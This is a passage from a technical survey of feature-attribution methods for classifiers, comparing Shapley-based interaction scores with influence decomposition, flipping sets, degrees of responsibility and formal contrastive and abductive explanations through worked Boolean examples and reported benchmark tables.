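| Shapley-Taylor | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.81 | 1.00 | 0.59 | 0.84 | 0.58 | 0.52 |

The values used to replace removed features often mattered more than the method. With zeros, no method in the table reliably found the rule in either artificial language. With better replacements, even removing both features at once found it perfectly. This simple method needs only one altered input per pair and doesn't subtract the features' separate effects, yet it also had the highest score on English. Indices that need more computation are therefore not always better at finding which features belong together.

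The results on artificial languages didn't predict those on English, where zeros were among the best replacements. Jumelet and Zuidema suggest that either the tests on artificial languages don't carry over, or RoBERTa relies less on syntactic structure than they expected. The English scores can't distinguish between these explanations, because nobody knows which interactions RoBERTa uses. The study also covered only pairwise interactions.

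Jumelet and Zuidema called for better approximations to make the Shapley-based indices usable on longer inputs. SHAP-IQ appeared the same year, and ProxySPEX and ProxySHAP have since extended interaction estimates to inputs with hundreds of features. Experiments with these methods mostly compare the estimates with exact index values or with the model's outputs on masked inputs. They don't address the attribution generalisation problem, Jumelet and Zuidema's term for whether a method that finds the right interactions in a small model with a known rule will also find them in a large language model.

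## Influence decomposition: how many inputs must change to alter the class

In *Influence Decompositions For Neural Network Attribution*, Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021) base attribution on how many features must change to alter the decision, which interaction scores don't measure. They note that most attribution methods perturb individual inputs and measure the effect on some output, and they argue that perturbing only a few inputs at a time hides important properties of a function. Influence decomposition therefore sorts influence into orders by the size of the input subset whose perturbation changes the class. This shows which inputs affect the decision only in coordination with others.

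The French classifier that MacLeod and colleagues describe shows how much an analyst can miss by changing only a few inputs. Suppose it picks the language of the majority of words, with ties counting as French, and receives a sentence of fifty French words. The class changes only if at least 26 of them are replaced with English words, and there are about 120 trillion ways to choose 26. An analyst who tested the words singly, in pairs and in triples would conclude that the class doesn't depend on the words at all. Shapley sampling is less prone to this problem because it removes groups of every size.

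### Flipping sets and influence order

The paper's abstract describes the orders in words, and the following definitions are one reading of it. A flipping set for an input is a set of features that someone can change so that the predicted class changes, while all the other features keep their values. It is minimal if no proper subset is also a flipping set. The influence order of feature i is the size of the smallest minimal flipping set that contains it:

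$$\mathrm{order}(i)=\min\{\,|S| : S\ni i,\ S\text{ is a minimal flipping set}\,\}$$

A feature in no minimal flipping set has no order. The lowest order among the features is the fewest inputs that must change together to alter the classification.

At the input (1,1,1), the three-feature model x1 AND (x2 OR x3) has two minimal flipping sets, {1} and {2,3}. Features x2 and x3 must change together because either one alone keeps the OR true. The sets {1,2}, {1,3} and {1,2,3} also change the class, but they aren't minimal because each contains {1}. Feature x1 therefore has order 1, while x2 and x3 have order 2.

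The definition requires minimality because a set that flips the class still does so when another feature is added, since the new feature can keep its value. Suppose the model had a fourth feature that it ignored. The set {1,4} would flip the class through x1 alone, so without the requirement x4 would get order 2, the same as x2 and x3. With the requirement, x4 has no order. More generally, if the smallest flipping set had k members, dropping the requirement would give every feature an order of at most k + 1, whether or not the model used it.

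Orders describe a single input and can vary a lot between inputs. The table covers all eight inputs of the three-feature model.

| Input | Class | Minimal flipping sets | Order of x1 | Order of x2 | Order of x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1 | {1}, {2,3} | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| (1,1,0) | 1 | {1}, {2} | 1 | 1 | none |
| (1,0,1) | 1 | {1}, {3} | 1 | none | 1 |
| (1,0,0) | 0 | {2}, {3} | none | 1 | 1 |
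| (0,1,1) | 0 | {1} | 1 | none | none |
| (0,1,0) | 0 | {1} | 1 | none | none |
| (0,0,1) | 0 | {1} | 1 | none | none |
| (0,0,0) | 0 | {1,2}, {1,3} | 2 | 2 | 2 |

At (1,1,0), x2 has no substitute, so changing it alone flips the class. Feature x3 has no order there, because changing it to 1 would only give x2 a substitute. At (0,0,0), even x1 must change together with another feature to flip the class.

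Mathematicians who study functions of bits define the influence of a bit as the probability that flipping it changes the output at a random input. *KKL theorem for the influence of a set of variables* (2024) uses this definition. Here x1 has an influence of 6/8, since {1} appears in six rows of the table, and x2 and x3 have 2/8 each. These equal the Banzhaf values at (1,1,1) because no feature of this model ever lowers the output. Because influence is an average over inputs, it doesn't show that flipping x2 and x3 together changes the class at (1,1,1), where flipping either alone does not.

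A feature's order doesn't show which other features must change with it. For example, the model (x1 OR x2) AND (x3 OR x4) has minimal flipping sets {1,2} and {3,4} at (1,1,1,1). All four features therefore have order 2, but changing x1 and x3 together doesn't change the class. Someone who wants to know which features to change needs the sets as well as their sizes.

### What the class leaves out

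The orders depend only on whether the class changes, so they don't reflect changes in a model's score that stay on one side of the threshold. Suppose a classifier adds 0.2 when x1 = 1, 0.2 when x2 = 1 and 0.6 when x3 = 1, and outputs class 1 when the total is at least 0.5. At (1,1,1) the total is 1. Changing x3 to 0 lowers the total to 0.4 and flips the class. Changing both x1 and x2 to 0 lowers it only to 0.6, so neither belongs to a minimal flipping set, although together they supply two fifths of the score. A feature that lowers a score from 0.51 to 0.49 when changed has order 1, even though the score changes by only 0.02.

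The orders also don't depend on which class replaces the original one. For a photograph of a dog, a change to another breed counts as much as a change to a lorry, unless the analyst first merges the breeds into one class.

An analyst looking for flipping sets, the sets of inputs whose change alters the predicted class, doesn't have to choose a scale for the output. Shapley values for probabilities generally differ from those for log-odds, but the model predicts the same class on either scale, so its flipping sets are the same too.

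Reing and colleagues report that their method correctly identifies higher-order attribution on several synthetic examples. They also show where it differs from existing methods on networks for MNIST (handwritten digits) and ImageNet (labelled photographs). The synthetic tests are better evidence of accuracy because their rules are known, as with Jumelet and Zuidema's artificial languages. A difference between two methods on an ImageNet network doesn't show which is right.

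### Dependence in data

The same team also sorted statistical dependence by subset size. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2021), in *Discovering Higher-Order Interactions Through Neural Information Decomposition*, consider n variables in a dataset and ask how large a group one has to examine before their dependence shows. They start from a family of measures based on entropy, H, which is the uncertainty about a variable or group of variables:

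$$C^{(k)}=\frac{1}{\binom{n-1}{k-1}}\sum_{|A|=k}H(X_A)-H(X_1,\dots,X_n)$$

The sum covers all groups A of k variables. Each variable belongs to C(n − 1, k − 1) of them, and the division corrects for this repetition. For k = 1, the measure is the sum of the separate uncertainties minus the joint uncertainty, so it is zero if the variables are independent. The measure never rises as k grows, and the drop from C⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ to C⁽ᵏ⁾ is the dependence attributed to groups of size k.

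Suppose two bits are random and a third is 1 when they differ. Each bit has an entropy of 1, each pair has 2, and all three together also have 2, because any two determine the third. So C⁽¹⁾ = 3 − 2 = 1, C⁽²⁾ = 6/2 − 2 = 1 and C⁽³⁾ = 2 − 2 = 0. All of the dependence, which is one bit, involves the three variables together, and no test on pairs would find it.

Computing the measures directly requires the entropy of every group of variables. Neural Information Decomposition (NID) instead trains a neural network to predict each variable from the others. Each layer takes a summary of smaller groups, combines it with one more variable at a time and averages the results into a new summary. NID uses the gain in prediction from one layer to the next as its estimate for the next group size.

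### Parity and error-correcting codes

Reing and colleagues tested NID on data in which small groups of variables look like noise. In the parity experiments, all but one of the variables were random bits, and the last indicated whether the others contained an odd or even number of ones. Each dataset had about 100,000 samples. They measured loss in nats, units of information based on the natural logarithm, so guessing a random bit gives a loss of 0.693.

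Three kinds of recurrent network, which read the variables in sequence, predicted the last bit almost perfectly with 5 and 10 variables but did no better than guessing with 15 and 20. MADE, a network that predicts each variable from those before it in some order, did better. With 20 variables, its loss was 0.475 when it used one order and below 0.1 when it used several.

NID had to predict every variable, not just the last, so its losses aren't directly comparable with these. With 20 variables, guessing them all gives a loss of 13.9 nats, and NID's loss was 11.1. Training a small extra network on NID's outputs reduced the loss to 0.05. Adding the same network didn't help autoencoders, which compress an input and then reconstruct it. Reing and colleagues conclude that NID had found the parity rule while the autoencoders had memorised noise. But the extra network doesn't split the dependence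 by group size, so its low loss is little evidence of whether NID's decomposition is accurate.

The other datasets came from maximum distance separable (MDS) codes, a type of error-correcting code in which any k symbols are independent but together determine all the rest. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2019), in *Maximizing multivariate information with error correcting codes*, had shown that these codes maximize C⁽ᵏ⁾, which makes them an extreme case of higher-order dependence.

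On the codes where k was 3, NID had a lower loss than every other type of model. Its loss on the 7-symbol code was 1.67 nats, compared with 4.27 for the best alternative. When k was 5, MADE did better than NID on both the 7-symbol and 11-symbol codes. NID's results varied widely between training runs. The extra network again reduced the loss, to 0.35 nats or less on all four codes.

For two of the datasets, the true split by group size is available for comparison.

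| Dependence in nats, by group size | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 5 variables, true value | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Parity of 5 variables, NID | 0 | 0 | 0.648 | 0.409 |
| MDS code (n = 7, k = 3), true value | 0 | 0 | 3.40 | 2.04 |
| MDS code (n = 7, k = 3), NID | 0 | 1.49 | 0.77 | 0.01 |

In both cases, NID detects dependence one size too early. Reing and colleagues attribute this to averaging, which lets information from larger groups into the early layers. Taking a maximum or minimum instead would keep the group sizes separate, but they found those operations too restrictive for the network to learn well. They consider the orders obtained with averaging close enough to the truth. But with 20-variable parity, NID had only five layers and still learned something about a rule that can't be detected in any group of fewer than 20 variables. A layer's number can therefore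 be far below the size of the group it draws on.

The sizes of the estimates are also unreliable. For parity they add up to 1.06 nats, although the data contain only 0.693, and for the code they add up to 2.27 instead of 5.45. The objective can be too high, although Reing and colleagues present it as a lower bound, because their derivation replaces an average over groups with a summary of all the groups, which can leave less uncertainty than the average group does. In five-variable parity, any three variables do not help predict a fourth, but a summary of every group of three can contain all four variables needed to predict the fifth.

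NID had a loss of 11.6 nats on recordings of 160 neurons in a salamander's retina, compared with 12.6 for the best autoencoder. The estimate for groups of three neurons was by far the largest. The true groups may be larger, because detection was early in the tests with known answers.

### Information order and influence order

NID as trained in these experiments doesn't single out an output. Reing and colleagues also define a directed version, which splits the information that a set of inputs X provides about a target Y:

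$$C_Y^{(k-1\|k)}=\operatorname*{mean}_{|B|=k-1}H(Y\mid X_B)-\operatorname*{mean}_{|A|=k}H(Y\mid X_A)$$

This is the average reduction in uncertainty about Y when someone who has seen k − 1 inputs sees one more. The reductions add up to the total information X provides about Y. If Y is a classifier's output, the directed version and influence decomposition both assign orders to the same function, but the orders can differ greatly. The table gives both for five cases with three binary inputs. Reing and colleagues give the information figures for parity and AND, and the rest follow from the formula.

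| Classifier and data | Bits at size 1 | Bits at size 2 | Bits at size 3 | Influence orders at (1,1,1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity, independent inputs | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x1 AND x2 AND x3, independent inputs | 0.138 | 0.156 | 0.250 | 1, 1, 1 |
| x1 AND (x2 OR x3), independent inputs | 0.215 | 0.322 | 0.417 | 1, 2, 2 |
| Majority vote, independent inputs | 0.189 | 0.311 | 0.500 | 2, 2, 2 |
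| Majority vote, three copies of one input | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2, 2, 2 |

Three-input parity has the highest possible information order, because predicting the output requires knowing all three inputs, but the lowest possible influence order, because changing any one input flips the output.

A high information order doesn't always mean that inputs work together. In one test by Reing and colleagues, the target is a copy of two independent input bits. Their formula assigns one bit of information to size 1 and one to size 2, although each input provides its bit independently of the other. They accept this mixing because their method uses far fewer terms than a full decomposition, in which the number of terms grows faster than exponentially with the number of inputs.

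The two rows for the majority vote use the same classifier on different data. When the inputs are copies, one input is enough to predict the output, so all the information moves to size 1. The influence orders stay at 2 because changing the outcome at (1,1,1) still requires changing two votes.

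## Other measures that search for a change to a subset

Researchers who study causation asked which inputs must change together long before anyone used influence decomposition to ask this about neural networks. *Responsibility and Blame* (Chockler and Halpern, 2004) gives the example of a majority vote among eleven people. Under the simplest test of causation, a vote caused the victory only if the winner would have lost without it. If the winner gets all eleven votes, no single vote is a cause, since changing one still leaves a 10–1 win. If the result is 6–5, every vote for the winner is a cause.

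### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern start from an earlier definition by Halpern and Pearl that lets other variables change first. A vote is a cause if some other votes could change without altering the result and leave this vote decisive. If k is the smallest number of other changes for which this works, the vote's degree of responsibility is

$$\frac{1}{k+1}$$

A vote that can never become decisive has a degree of 0. In the 11–0 election, five other people have to switch sides before a voter's own switch can change the winner, so each voter has a degree of 1/6. In a 6–5 election, no one else has to switch first, so each winning voter has a degree of 1.

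In the three-feature model x1 AND (x2 OR x3) at (1,1,1), x1 is already decisive, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Features x2 and x3 each become decisive once the other changes to 0, so each has a degree of 1/2. These degrees are the reciprocals of the influence orders 1, 2 and 2. The highest degree of responsibility among a classifier's features is 1 divided by the size of its smallest flipping set. Chockler and Halpern suggest a similar use in engineering, where a degree of 1/3 means that a system can survive any two simultaneous failures.

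For individual features, the reciprocal rule can fail if some changes push the model back towards its original class. For example, for x1 OR (x3 AND NOT x2) at (1,1,1), the only minimal flipping set is {1}, so x3 has no influence order. But if x1 and x2 both change to 0, the class stays at 1 only because x3 is 1, so x3 has a degree of 1/3.

The degree also depends on which variables the causal model includes. In one of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. If the model includes only who threw and whether the bottle broke, the outcome is a simple OR of the two throws, and each throw has a degree of 1/2. If it also includes whose rock hit the bottle, Billy's degree falls to 0. A table of a classifier's inputs and outputs is like the first model because it leaves out the steps in between.

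There is some evidence that people assign responsibility in roughly this way. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, describes experiments by Gerstenberg and Lagnado in which groups played a triangle-counting game. Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either the simple test of causation or a rule based on the size of each player's error.

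Computing the measure requires searching over sets of other variables. With binary variables, deciding whether a variable is a cause at all is NP-complete. Finding its degree takes a binary search on k, and each step is a similarly hard test of whether k is below some number. For a thousand variables, the search takes only about ten steps, but any of them may take exponential time with known algorithms.

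*Influence in Classification via Cooperative Game Theory* (Datta et al., 2015) applies the idea to classifiers without searching over sets. For each record in a dataset, it counts how many alternative values of a feature would change the class if the other features stayed fixed. With binary features and every possible input in the dataset, this count is proportional to the influence of a bit, so it also misses the joint role of x2 and x3 at (1,1,1).

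### Contrastive and abductive explanations

Formal explainability treats a classifier as a logical formula and uses automated solvers to prove statements about it. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues (2020) study two kinds of explanation in *On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations*. A contrastive explanation is a minimal set of features whose values can be changed to change the class, so it is the same as a minimal flipping set. An abductive explanation is a minimal set of features whose current values guarantee the class, whatever values the other features take.

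For an input v with class c, a set B can alter the class if

$$\exists x:\ x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\notin B,\ \text{ and } f(x)\ne c$$

and a set A guarantees the class if

$$\forall x:\ \text{if } x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in A,\ \text{ then } f(x)=c$$

At (1,1,1), the three-feature model has the contrastive explanations {1} and {2,3}. Its abductive explanations are {1,2} and {1,3}, because the output is always 1 when x1 and either x2 or x3 stay at 1.

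A hitting set of a collection shares at least one member with every set in it. The abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa, so each list determines the other. A set that hits both {1} and {2,3} must contain x1 and either x2 or x3, so the minimal hitting sets are {1,2} and {1,3}. A set that hits both of those must contain either x1 or both x2 and x3, which gives {1} and {2,3} again.

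This is because fixing the features in A guarantees the class exactly when the remaining features contain no flipping set. Every flipping set then includes a member of A, so A is a hitting set. The argument also works in reverse, because a set can change the class exactly when it overlaps every set that guarantees the class. Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues derive the result from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on diagnosing faults. They start from the contradictory claim that an input has its actual values and the model gives it a different class. Abductive explanations are the minimal sets of values that keep the claim contradictory, and contrastive explanations are the minimal sets whose removal makes the claim consistent.

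One of their examples has the same structure as the three-feature model. A decision tree predicts that a user will read something if it is short and either starts a new thread or has a known author. For an item with all three properties, length alone is a flipping set, and so are thread and author together. By their theorem, "short and known author" is therefore an abductive explanation, but they give "short and new" as the only one.

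Marques-Silva (2022) notes in *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* that the duality also implies that a feature appears in some abductive explanation exactly when it appears in some contrastive one. A feature with no influence order is therefore never needed to guarantee the class, which is how some critics of Shapley scores define irrelevance.

### Finding one minimal set

The usual way to find a contrastive explanation is to start with all the features and delete the unnecessary ones. Changing all the features can change the class unless the classifier gives every input the same class. For each feature in turn, a solver checks whether changing only the others still in the set could change the class. If so, the search drops the feature. One pass is enough because a feature the search couldn't drop earlier can't become unnecessary as the set shrinks.

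In the three-feature model, if the search tries x1 first, it drops x1, because {2,3} can alter the class, and then has to keep x2 and x3. If it tries x3 first, it drops x3, then x2, and ends with {1}. Both results are minimal, but only {1} is minimum, meaning that no other flipping set is smaller. With n features, deletion takes about n solver calls and guarantees only a minimal set. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) describes a similar procedure for abductive explanations of neural networks.

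To find the smallest abductive explanation, the analyst can use the duality by collecting some flipping sets and taking the smallest set that hits them all as a candidate. If the collection contains only {1}, the candidate is {1}. The solver finds that fixing x1 doesn't guarantee the class, because (1,0,0) has class 0, and this counterexample gives the flipping set {2,3}. The next candidate, {1,2}, does guarantee the class, and no smaller set can, because it would miss a known flipping set. Finding a minimum hitting set is NP-hard, but *Formally Explaining Neural Networks within Reactive Systems* (2023) reports that this method is often faster in practice than computing minimum explanations directly.

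A flipping set doesn't show how much the flip depends on the unchanged features. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) therefore adds to the set the new values and a list of features that must stay fixed. For example, at (1,1,0), changing x2 to 0 gives class 0 as long as x3 stays at 0, whatever the value of x1. The method first finds a contrastive explanation, then an abductive explanation for the changed input.

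### Robustness-based explanations

These definitions count features and ignore how far each one moves. Hsieh, Yeh and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis*, measure the distance instead. For a set S, they look for the smallest perturbation δ that changes the class while leaving every feature outside S alone:

$$\varepsilon(S)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|_2\quad\text{such that } f(x+\delta)\ne f(x)\ \text{ and } \delta_i=0 \text{ for } i\notin S$$

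If R is the set of features that an explanation marks as relevant, a slight change to R should be enough to flip the class, so ε(R) should be small. Flipping it by changing only the other features should take a large change, so ε(N∖R) should be large. These two conditions are graded versions of the two formal explanations. If no change to the other features can flip the class, ε(N∖R) is infinite and R guarantees the class.

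Hsieh and colleagues estimate ε with projected gradient descent, an attack that repeatedly adjusts the input in the direction that most helps to change the class. After each step, it resets the features outside S. The attack can only overestimate ε, because it may miss a closer flip. A low score for the relevant features therefore reflects a flip that the attack found, but a high score for the others may only mean that it missed a closer one.

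Their simplest method builds R greedily, adding whichever feature improves the score most at each step. Like removing one feature at a time, this can overlook redundant features, which flip the class only when they change together. A second method, Greedy-AS, adds random subsets of the unchosen features to R, measures ε for each and fits an additive regression to the results. It then adds the features with the best coefficients to R and repeats. In the first round, these coefficients are Banzhaf values, so the method uses an average over coalitions to guide its search for a flip.

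Hsieh and colleagues used 5,000 subsets per regression and added 5% of the features in each round. Each attack takes up to 100 gradient steps, so a round can take 500,000 steps, not counting the binary search over perturbation sizes. They tested the methods on 100 examples per dataset, using a small network for MNIST digits and a ResNet, a standard image classifier, for ImageNet. The table gives the area under the curve of ε against the size of the relevant set, from 5% to 45% of the features.

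| Method | MNIST: relevant features (lower is better) | MNIST: other features (higher is better) | ImageNet: relevant features (lower is better) | ImageNet: other features (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy-AS | 82.81 | 98.01 | 43.97 | 31.62 |
| Banzhaf values from one regression | 83.59 | 86.37 | 47.07 | 24.54 |
| Simple greedy | 171.56 | 83.57 | 58.45 | 21.16 |
| Gradient | 91.72 | 88.00 | 45.53 | 27.13 |
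| SHAP | 101.49 | 75.48 | 60.02 | 18.25 |
| Random ranking | 193.75 | 64.44 | 56.11 | 17.98 |

Greedy-AS has the best score in every column, but Hsieh and colleagues acknowledge that they designed it to optimise these scores. Its lead over the gradient on ImageNet's relevant features wasn't statistically significant. The results for its two components, a simple greedy search and a single regression, are more informative. The greedy search did little better than a random ranking on MNIST's relevant features and slightly worse on ImageNet's, while the regression came close to Greedy-AS on both. Most of Greedy-AS's ability to find features that can flip the class with a small change therefore comes from averaging over subsets.

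Greedy-AS also had the best result on five of six tests that insert or delete features using random replacement values, although the ranking changes with other replacements. It can highlight black pixels in an image of a digit, whereas methods that use black as the replacement value ignore them. When Hsieh and colleagues ask why the network doesn't classify a 7 as a 9, the method highlights the empty area at the upper left, where extra white pixels would close the loop. When they ask why it isn't a 2, the highlighted area moves to the lower right.

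### What an exact search costs

An MNIST image has 784 pixels, which form 306,936 pairs, about 80 million triples and 2.4 trillion sets of five. Each pixel can also take many values. Solvers avoid listing these sets, but no known algorithm is fast for every model.

To see why, suppose a classifier computes a logical formula g that is false on the input where every variable is false. A flipping set exists exactly when g can be made true, and the smallest one is the smallest set of variables that makes g true when they are switched to true and the rest stay false. Even deciding whether a flipping set exists is therefore NP-hard. It is also NP-hard for neural networks with ReLU activations.

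The search is easy for some simpler models. If a two-class model adds up a separate term for each feature, the analyst can find a smallest set that flips the class by changing features in order of how much each can lower the score, stopping when the class flips. For decision trees with binary features, *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* (2021) proves that an algorithm can list every contrastive explanation in polynomial time. Each leaf with a different class gives one candidate, the set of features on which the input disagrees with the path to that leaf. For example, a tree for the three-feature model that splits on x1, then x2, then x3 has two leaves with class 0, which give {1} and {2,3} at the input (1,1,1). No such general result holds for the abductive explanations of trees.

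For neural networks, Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva translate the model into linear constraints with a yes-or-no variable for each ReLU. They trained networks with hidden layers of 16 and 8 neurons on 21 tabular datasets with 7 to 60 features. The largest network had 1,121 parameters. The solver found a minimal flipping set, with its list of fixed features, for all 3,755 predictions, taking 0.31 seconds on average and 28 seconds at most. More than half of these sets contained a single feature, and the largest contained 25.

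Finding every flip that changes the fewest features is much harder than finding one minimal flipping set. On tree ensembles for the same datasets, finding one minimal set took 0.78 seconds on average. The search for all the flips that change the fewest features reached its five-minute limit in 428 of the 3,755 cases. Searches that finished found up to 17,697 such flips each.

One compromise for larger networks is to let each feature move only a limited distance, so that the analyst can use existing tools for verifying neural networks. Huang and Marques-Silva connected formal explanations with research on adversarial robustness in *From Robustness to Explainability and Back Again* (2023). VeriX, a method that uses verification tools, makes one query per feature, so a 50 × 50 image takes 2,500 queries. To reduce the number of time-outs in a comparison of running times, *Space Explanations of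 Neural Network Classification* (2025) used networks with only two hidden layers of 50 neurons.

In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) speed up the search for abductive explanations by clearing many features at once. They warn against clearing features based on separate tests, since two features that don't change the class individually can change it together, like x2 and x3. Their method computes a linear upper bound on how much each feature could help a rival class. If the original class leads by 3 under this bound and each of several pixels could reduce the lead by at most 0.5, any five of them can vary freely. Boumazouza and colleagues report the first explanations of this kind for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs. The bounds overestimate the features' effects, so the explanation guarantees the class but may include features that an exact search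 would drop.

### What a failed search means

If running the model on the changed input confirms a flip, the changed features form a flipping set, whether the change came from a solver, a gradient attack or a guess. A heuristic search may miss a flip, so failing to find one doesn't prove that none exists.

Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva measured how often this happens. They ran three popular heuristic methods on the same small neural networks, where the solver had found a flip for all 3,755 predictions.

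| Method | Predictions with a confirmed flip | Mean number of features changed |
|---|---|---|
| Exact solver | 3,755 | 2.06 |
| DiCE | 3,755 | 2.08 |
| Growing Spheres | 3,692 | 9.84 |
| Wachter and colleagues' optimisation | 3,357 | 20.12 |

The optimisation method missed a flip in 398 cases, more than a tenth of the total. Growing Spheres missed one in 63, and when it succeeded it usually changed far more features than necessary. The heuristic DiCE, however, changed fewer features than the solver in about a fifth of cases, which is possible because deletion finds a minimal set, not necessarily the smallest. The number of features in any confirmed flip is therefore only an upper limit on the size of the smallest flipping set.

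Proving that no smaller set of changes flips the class can take far more calls than finding a set that does. Take the French classifier that goes by the majority of words, and suppose each of the fifty French words has one fixed English replacement. Replacing all of them flips the class, which takes one call. The analyst then restores the words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the sentence classified as English. After 50 more calls, this produces a flipping set of 26 words. To prove that no smaller set works, an analyst who doesn't know the classifier's rule would have to test every set of up to 25 words. There are about 630 trillion of these sets, and testing them all at a thousand calls a second would take nearly 20,000 years.

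A verifier that can inspect the network may rule out a flip much faster, but it may run out of time. *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks* (De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban, 2025) therefore distinguishes three results: a proof that no flip exists within the permitted distance, an actual flip, and an inconclusive search. Earlier methods put features with inconclusive results in the explanation along with those that had produced a flip. For one MNIST network with about 230,000 ReLUs, the resulting explanation covered much of the image. The new method, FaVeX, reports the two groups separately and found flips on networks with hundreds of thousands of activations.

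Inconclusive results also affect what later flips prove. In an example with nine features, a basic deletion search takes them in order and first proves that no permitted change to x1 through x5 can alter the class. Adding x6 produces a flip, which must therefore involve x6. The search then keeps x6 fixed and tries x7 with the first five, but the verifier times out. It leaves x7 free to vary, adds x8 and finds another flip. This proves that x1 through x5, x7 and x8 form a flipping set, but not that x8 is needed, because the flip might be possible without it.

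## Whether to average over coalitions or to look for one that changes the class

Shapley values and flipping sets can lead to opposite conclusions about the same prediction. Three models small enough to check by hand show where this happens. In each, every feature equals 1, the analyst removes a feature by setting it to 0, and v(S) is 1 if the model still gives the original class and 0 otherwise.

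### Parity, redundant detectors and an exact set

A parity model outputs whether its inputs contain an even or odd number of ones. When it has four input bits and all are 1, the count is even. Removing any one bit leaves three ones and flips the class, so every bit has influence order 1. Yet every Shapley value is 0. Adding a bit to the empty coalition makes the count odd, so the bit contributes −1. It contributes +1 when added to one other bit, −1 when added to two and +1 when added to three. The Shapley value weights these four coalition sizes equally, so the contributions cancel.

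The zeros depend on the number of bits. Removing one bit flips the class in both the four-bit and the five-bit model, but with five bits the full input and the empty coalition fall into different classes, so each bit gets 1/5. Scoring pairs doesn't solve the problem, because the Shapley interaction index gives every pair of the four bits 2/3, which shows that the bits interact but not that changing one of them is enough to flip the class.

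Averaging copes better with redundancy. Suppose an alarm sounds if at least one of ten detectors is on, and the model ignores its other inputs. The only minimal flipping set contains all ten detectors. An analyst who tests small sets first has to go through the 1,022 smaller sets of detectors before reaching it. Random coalitions reach it quickly if the sampler draws the size first. When every size from 0 to n is equally likely, a coalition excludes all ten detectors with probability 1/11, however many other inputs there are. Drawing the size in this way is equivalent to drawing an inclusion probability q between 0 and 1 and then keeping each feature with probability q, so the chance is

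$$\int_0^1 (1-q)^{10}\,dq=\frac{1}{11}$$

If the sampler instead decides whether to keep each feature by a coin toss, q is always 1/2 and the chance of finding the flip falls to 1/2¹⁰, or 1/1,024. Fifty size-uniform draws miss the flip less than 1% of the time, while a thousand coin-toss draws miss it 38% of the time. The scores differ similarly because each detector matters only when the other nine are absent, which gives it a Shapley value of 1/10 but a Banzhaf value of only 1/512.

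A search can be fast here too. Removing all ten detectors flips the class in one call, and restoring them one at a time shows in ten more calls that the class flips only when all ten are removed. You can't tell this from the Shapley values, because each detector also scores 1/10 in a model that adds 0.1 per detector, when v is the model's total. If that model sounds the alarm at 0.5 or above, removing six detectors is enough to silence it.

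The hardest case for averaging is a model with 20 features whose class changes only if the analyst removes one exact set of five, F, and keeps the other fifteen. There are 21 possible sizes and 15,504 coalitions of fifteen features, so a size-uniform sampler draws the decisive coalition once in 21 × 15,504 = 325,584 draws. A feature in F changes the class only by joining that coalition, so its Shapley value is

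$$\frac{15!\,4!}{20!}=\frac{1}{77{,}520}$$

Each of the other fifteen features gets −1/232,560, and the twenty scores add up to 0 because the full and empty coalitions have the same class. An estimate accurate to within 0.0001 could be zero for every feature. A search through sets of increasing size finds F after at most 21,699 calls. Starting with all twenty features removed doesn't help this time, because removing them all doesn't change the class.

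### Chance failures and deliberate changes

Whether a score of 1/77,520 is too small depends on how the inputs come to change. Suppose the twenty features are sensors that each fail independently with a probability of 1%. The chance that exactly the five sensors in F fail is 0.01⁵ × 0.99¹⁵, or about 9 in 100 billion. An engineer who treated F as the system's main weakness would spend effort on an event that almost never occurs. But someone who knows the model and can switch off those five sensors can cause the flip at will, and a score near zero would dangerously mislead the person defending the system.

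The same objection applies to searches in general. A set counts as flipping the class if the class changes on a single odd input, even one that would never occur in practice. Averaging at least gives such an input little weight.

The Shapley weights don't describe ordinary failures either. They make every coalition size equally likely, whereas twenty sensors with a 1% failure rate are all working 82% of the time. Failures may also be linked. Ten independent detectors with that failure rate would all fail once in 10²⁰ cases, but one power cut could disable them all. Neither a Shapley value nor the size of a flipping set gives the probability of a flip under realistic failures, so an analyst who wants that probability should estimate it directly.

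### Shapley values and relevance

Huang and Marques-Silva have a more basic objection. They call a feature relevant to a prediction if it belongs to at least one abductive explanation, a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the class. They found classifiers where an irrelevant feature has a nonzero Shapley value, where a relevant feature has a value of zero, and where an irrelevant feature has the highest score. Their value function averages the output over all possible values of the missing features.

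The simplest of these problems occurs even in a two-feature model, such as x1 OR x2 at the input (1,0). Here x2 is irrelevant because x1 = 1 guarantees an output of 1. The average output is 3/4 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known and 1/2 when only x2 is known. So x2 contributes −1/4 if it comes first and 0 if it comes after x1, which gives it a Shapley value of −1/8.

This score is calculated correctly, since learning that x2 is 0 makes an output of 1 less likely for someone who doesn't yet know x1. But it is misleading if a reader takes a nonzero score to mean that the prediction depends on x2.

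Shapley values can also rank features in the wrong order when the class labels are numbers. Suppose a model gives class 1 whenever x1 = 1. When x1 = 0, it gives class 4 if x2 = 0 and class 0 if x2 = 1. At (1,1), x1 alone guarantees the class. The average label is 1.5 when neither feature is known, 1 when only x1 is known, 0.5 when only x2 is known and 1 when both are known. Feature x1 contributes −0.5 if it comes first and +0.5 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The Shapley value of x2 is −0.5.

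One reply is to keep Shapley's formula and change the value function, as Huang and Marques-Silva themselves did in later work with Olivier Létoffé. If v(S) is the probability that the class stays the same, the numbers used as class labels no longer matter. In the last example, x1 then gets 1/2 and x2 gets 0. This doesn't help with x1 OR x2, where the output is already 0 or 1 and x2 still gets −1/8.

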